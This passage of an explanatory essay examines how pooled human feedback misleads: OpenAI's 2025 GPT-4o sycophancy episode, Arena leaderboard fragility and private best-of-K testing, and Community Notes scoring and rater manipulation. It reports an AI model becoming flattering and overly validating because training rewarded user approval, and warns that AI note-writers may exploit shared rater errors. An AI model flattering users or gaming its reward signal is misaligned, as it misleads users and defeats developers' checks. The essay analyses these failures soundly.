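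OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a few days later. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

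A small change in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training amplifies that lead. The number of votes behind the thumbs signal doesn't enter the calculation.

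OpenAI did not disclose how many votes it used. If one weekly user in a thousand rated a single answer, the company would have had 500,000 votes a week. That many votes would measure users' taste for flattery very precisely but would not reduce it, just as adding labels does not reduce labellers' preference for longer answers. The extra votes would still help with rare faults. If one answer in 10,000 has a certain fault, 10,000 votes will cover about one example and 500,000 will cover about fifty.

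### Why the checks missed it

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

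*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe the same decision. Users in the A/B test preferred the update and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

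The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs signal because both relied on users' immediate reactions. If users reward flattery when they press a button, they will probably also reward it in a test, so the test repeats the error in the thumbs signal. A few experts noticed the problem because their judgements didn't depend on users' immediate reactions. This case doesn't show that a developer should always trust a few experts over a large test, since OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

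It is also unclear whether the users were mistaken. Some may have wanted a warmer chatbot, and those who complained loudly after the release may not have been typical. But a thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, while the harm from constant validation may build up over weeks. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### How much of the cause is known

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company wrote that each change "may have played a part". To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, and it reports no such comparison in either of its accounts. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, internal teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This finding supports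 OpenAI's explanation, but it is second-hand, and outsiders can't examine the investigation behind it.

The restored version dated from March, before the additional signal was introduced, yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. The April signal therefore cannot explain all of the problem. User approval seems to have contributed, but how much is unknown.

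OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users, though its tests may have improved.

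### How votes become a leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models using pooled votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each response. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

The fit accounts for opponents' strength and can compare models that have never been matched against each other. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model should win 64% of votes between the two. *RSI Arena* (2026), a research project that uses the same kind of fit, gives this conversion for its own ratings. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time.

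As in RLHF, most of the averaging is across prompts, so the models' ranking can change if many visitors favour a feature that some models display more than others.

### Two votes out of 57,477

First place can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In an older public Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the same version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have the greatest influence because the scoring formula assigns them such a low probability.

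| Source of comparisons | Removals that change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. In the basketball row, removing 17 games out of more than 100,000 changes the top team, even though nobody votes on the results. A fragile first place therefore mainly indicates that the leaders are close together, and does not by itself show that the voters are unreliable. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. They may be right, but MT-bench also has only six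 models, so large gaps between them are more likely. It is safer to treat near-equal scores as a tie and to trust large differences more.

Deliberate manipulation can also succeed with few votes. Huang and colleagues cite work in which adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. In another experiment they cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Arena's rule is not strategyproof, and people with a stake in a model have a reason to misreport their preferences. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a filter added in September 2025 removes votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings very little.

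### Testing many versions and publishing one

Model makers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. They object that a company can try many versions and publish only the best score. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

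This is best-of-K selection again, applied to whole models instead of responses. To measure the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model on Arena's leaderboard for image questions. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score had a typical error of about 11 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise.

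The dispute is about the size of the gain. In simulations, Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives results closer to Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a typical error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good versions will be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, the highest score among 27 such versions would be about 22 points too high. An excess of 22 points could affect the order of closely ranked leaders, but it would raise the expected share of wins against an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%.

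If the versions really differ, the company also gains by finding the one that voters like best. Arena sees this as a service because the published model is then better, but whether it is better depends on what voters reward. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Fresh votes after a model's release remove the luck from its score, but not the benefit of appealing to a bias that new voters share with the old ones.

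Singh and colleagues also studied who receives the data. They estimated that Google's models took part in 19.2% of the battles and OpenAI's in 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. Arena accused them of putting the share of open models at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. Most of this disagreement comes from definitions, because Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

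Arena data can help a model maker tune its models to the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be on the real leaderboard.

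Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. It now keeps a public list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score. Willison also argues that publishing the hidden scores would show how well each company is doing at building useful models.

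### Correcting for style

Arena also tries to remove the effect of presentation. Its "style control" adds features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

*log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + style weights × style differences*

The features are length and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. According to *RSI Arena*, Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

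*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena. After allowing for the models' identities and other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. That is about 30 points on Arena's scale, more than a developer would gain by luck from picking the best of 27 private versions. Controlling for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 models, but the overall order hardly moved (the correlation between the ratings before and after was 0.985). Correcting for style therefore matters most for models that have similar ratings or format their answers unusually. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, a few models fell a long way once the ranking allowed for style.

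Like the coefficients from preference datasets, these estimates don't show how much of the preference is a mistake. An adjustment that removes the whole effect of headers may therefore penalise a model for writing clearly. The adjustment also doesn't correct for preferences it doesn't measure, such as those for flattery or confidence.

Biases can appear or disappear when a site changes how it collects votes. On compar:IA the answer in the first position won 49.94% of decisive votes, so position made no detectable difference. In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and found two new biases there. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena could add both features to its formula because it knew where each answer appeared and which company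 had made each model. In June 2026 it also launched a ranking of AI agents that relies partly on what users do, such as downloading files or retrying a task, instead of on votes alone.

### Community Notes

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, doesn't simply count approvals. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the programme's original title. In its basic form it works as follows:

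1. Each rating becomes a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful.
2. The algorithm fits this formula to all the ratings at once:

   *rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint*

3. A penalty on large values falls more heavily on helpfulness and leniency than on the viewpoint terms, so the fit uses viewpoint to explain approval where it can.
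4. X shows the note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40.

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from which raters tend to approve of the same notes, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. If a note's supporters all have similar viewpoints, the product in the formula accounts for their approval, so the note gets little credit for it.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1, ten have −1, and the overall average rating is 0.3. If we ignore leniency and the penalty, a note's helpfulness is the midpoint of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.3.

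| | Approvals in camp of 90 | Approvals in camp of 10 | Total | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 72 | 8 | 80 | 0.5 |

Note A has more approvals, but X would show only note B because 80% of each camp approves of it. Everyone in one camp approves of A, and no one in the other does. Adding another thousand raters like the first 90 would not get A shown.

The rule therefore discounts errors shared within only one camp, but not errors common to both, because it treats approval from both sides as evidence of helpfulness. If nearly everyone believes a medical myth, a note that repeats the myth can pass.

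The notes that do pass seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Allen and colleagues (2024, *JAMA*) checked a sample of 205 notes on that subject and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. Medical claims are relatively easy to check against published sources, so the figure may be lower for notes about politics.

Coverage is much weaker. *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. It reported that 209 (74%) did not show such a note to all users. The Center, a campaign group that X had sued, chose the posts itself, so the percentage may not hold for X as a whole. But a rule that requires opposing camps to agree will tend to leave posts without notes on the subjects where those camps disagree most.

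Waiting also delays notes, and posts spread fastest when they are new. In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with combinations of similar posts that did not. Notes reduced reposts by about 46% after they were attached. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only 11% to 12%, because much of the spread happened before the note appeared.

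Because notes need agreement across camps, coordinated raters can block notes more easily than they can promote them. In the example, note B would fall below 0.40 if three of its eight supporters in the smaller camp changed their ratings. Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, found in simulations that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Real raters may coordinate less well, and X has added safeguards to the basic formula, so the simulations show that suppression is possible but not how often it happens.

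In July 2025 X announced a pilot in which AI systems write notes and people still rate them. If developers train these systems to get high ratings, the systems may learn to exploit mistakes that both camps make, which the formula does not guard against.

### What outsiders can check

The three operators disclose very different amounts. X publishes its notes, ratings and code, so researchers can recalculate which notes should appear. Arena publishes its code and a fraction of its votes, but not the scores of private versions. OpenAI has released neither the thumbs data nor the April reward signals, and most of the evidence about its decision comes from its own posts and employees.

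Testing a product from outside is a partial substitute. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 14 scripted conversations of 20 turns each. Two graders scored the models' behaviour in both the chat interface and the API used by software developers. When the auditors tested the same API endpoint two months apart, the behaviour reversed completely. An audit can describe a model on the day of the test, but outsiders can't tell what caused a later difference if the operator doesn't announce its changes.

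These cases show that shared leanings persist across very large numbers of votes and can affect products with hundreds of millions of users. They don't show how often this happens, because the public learns mainly about failures that users notice or operators choose to explain. They also don't show how the same product would have behaved with a different feedback signal. Slaughter and colleagues could build a comparison group from public posts, but OpenAI has not released a version of the April GPT-4o trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
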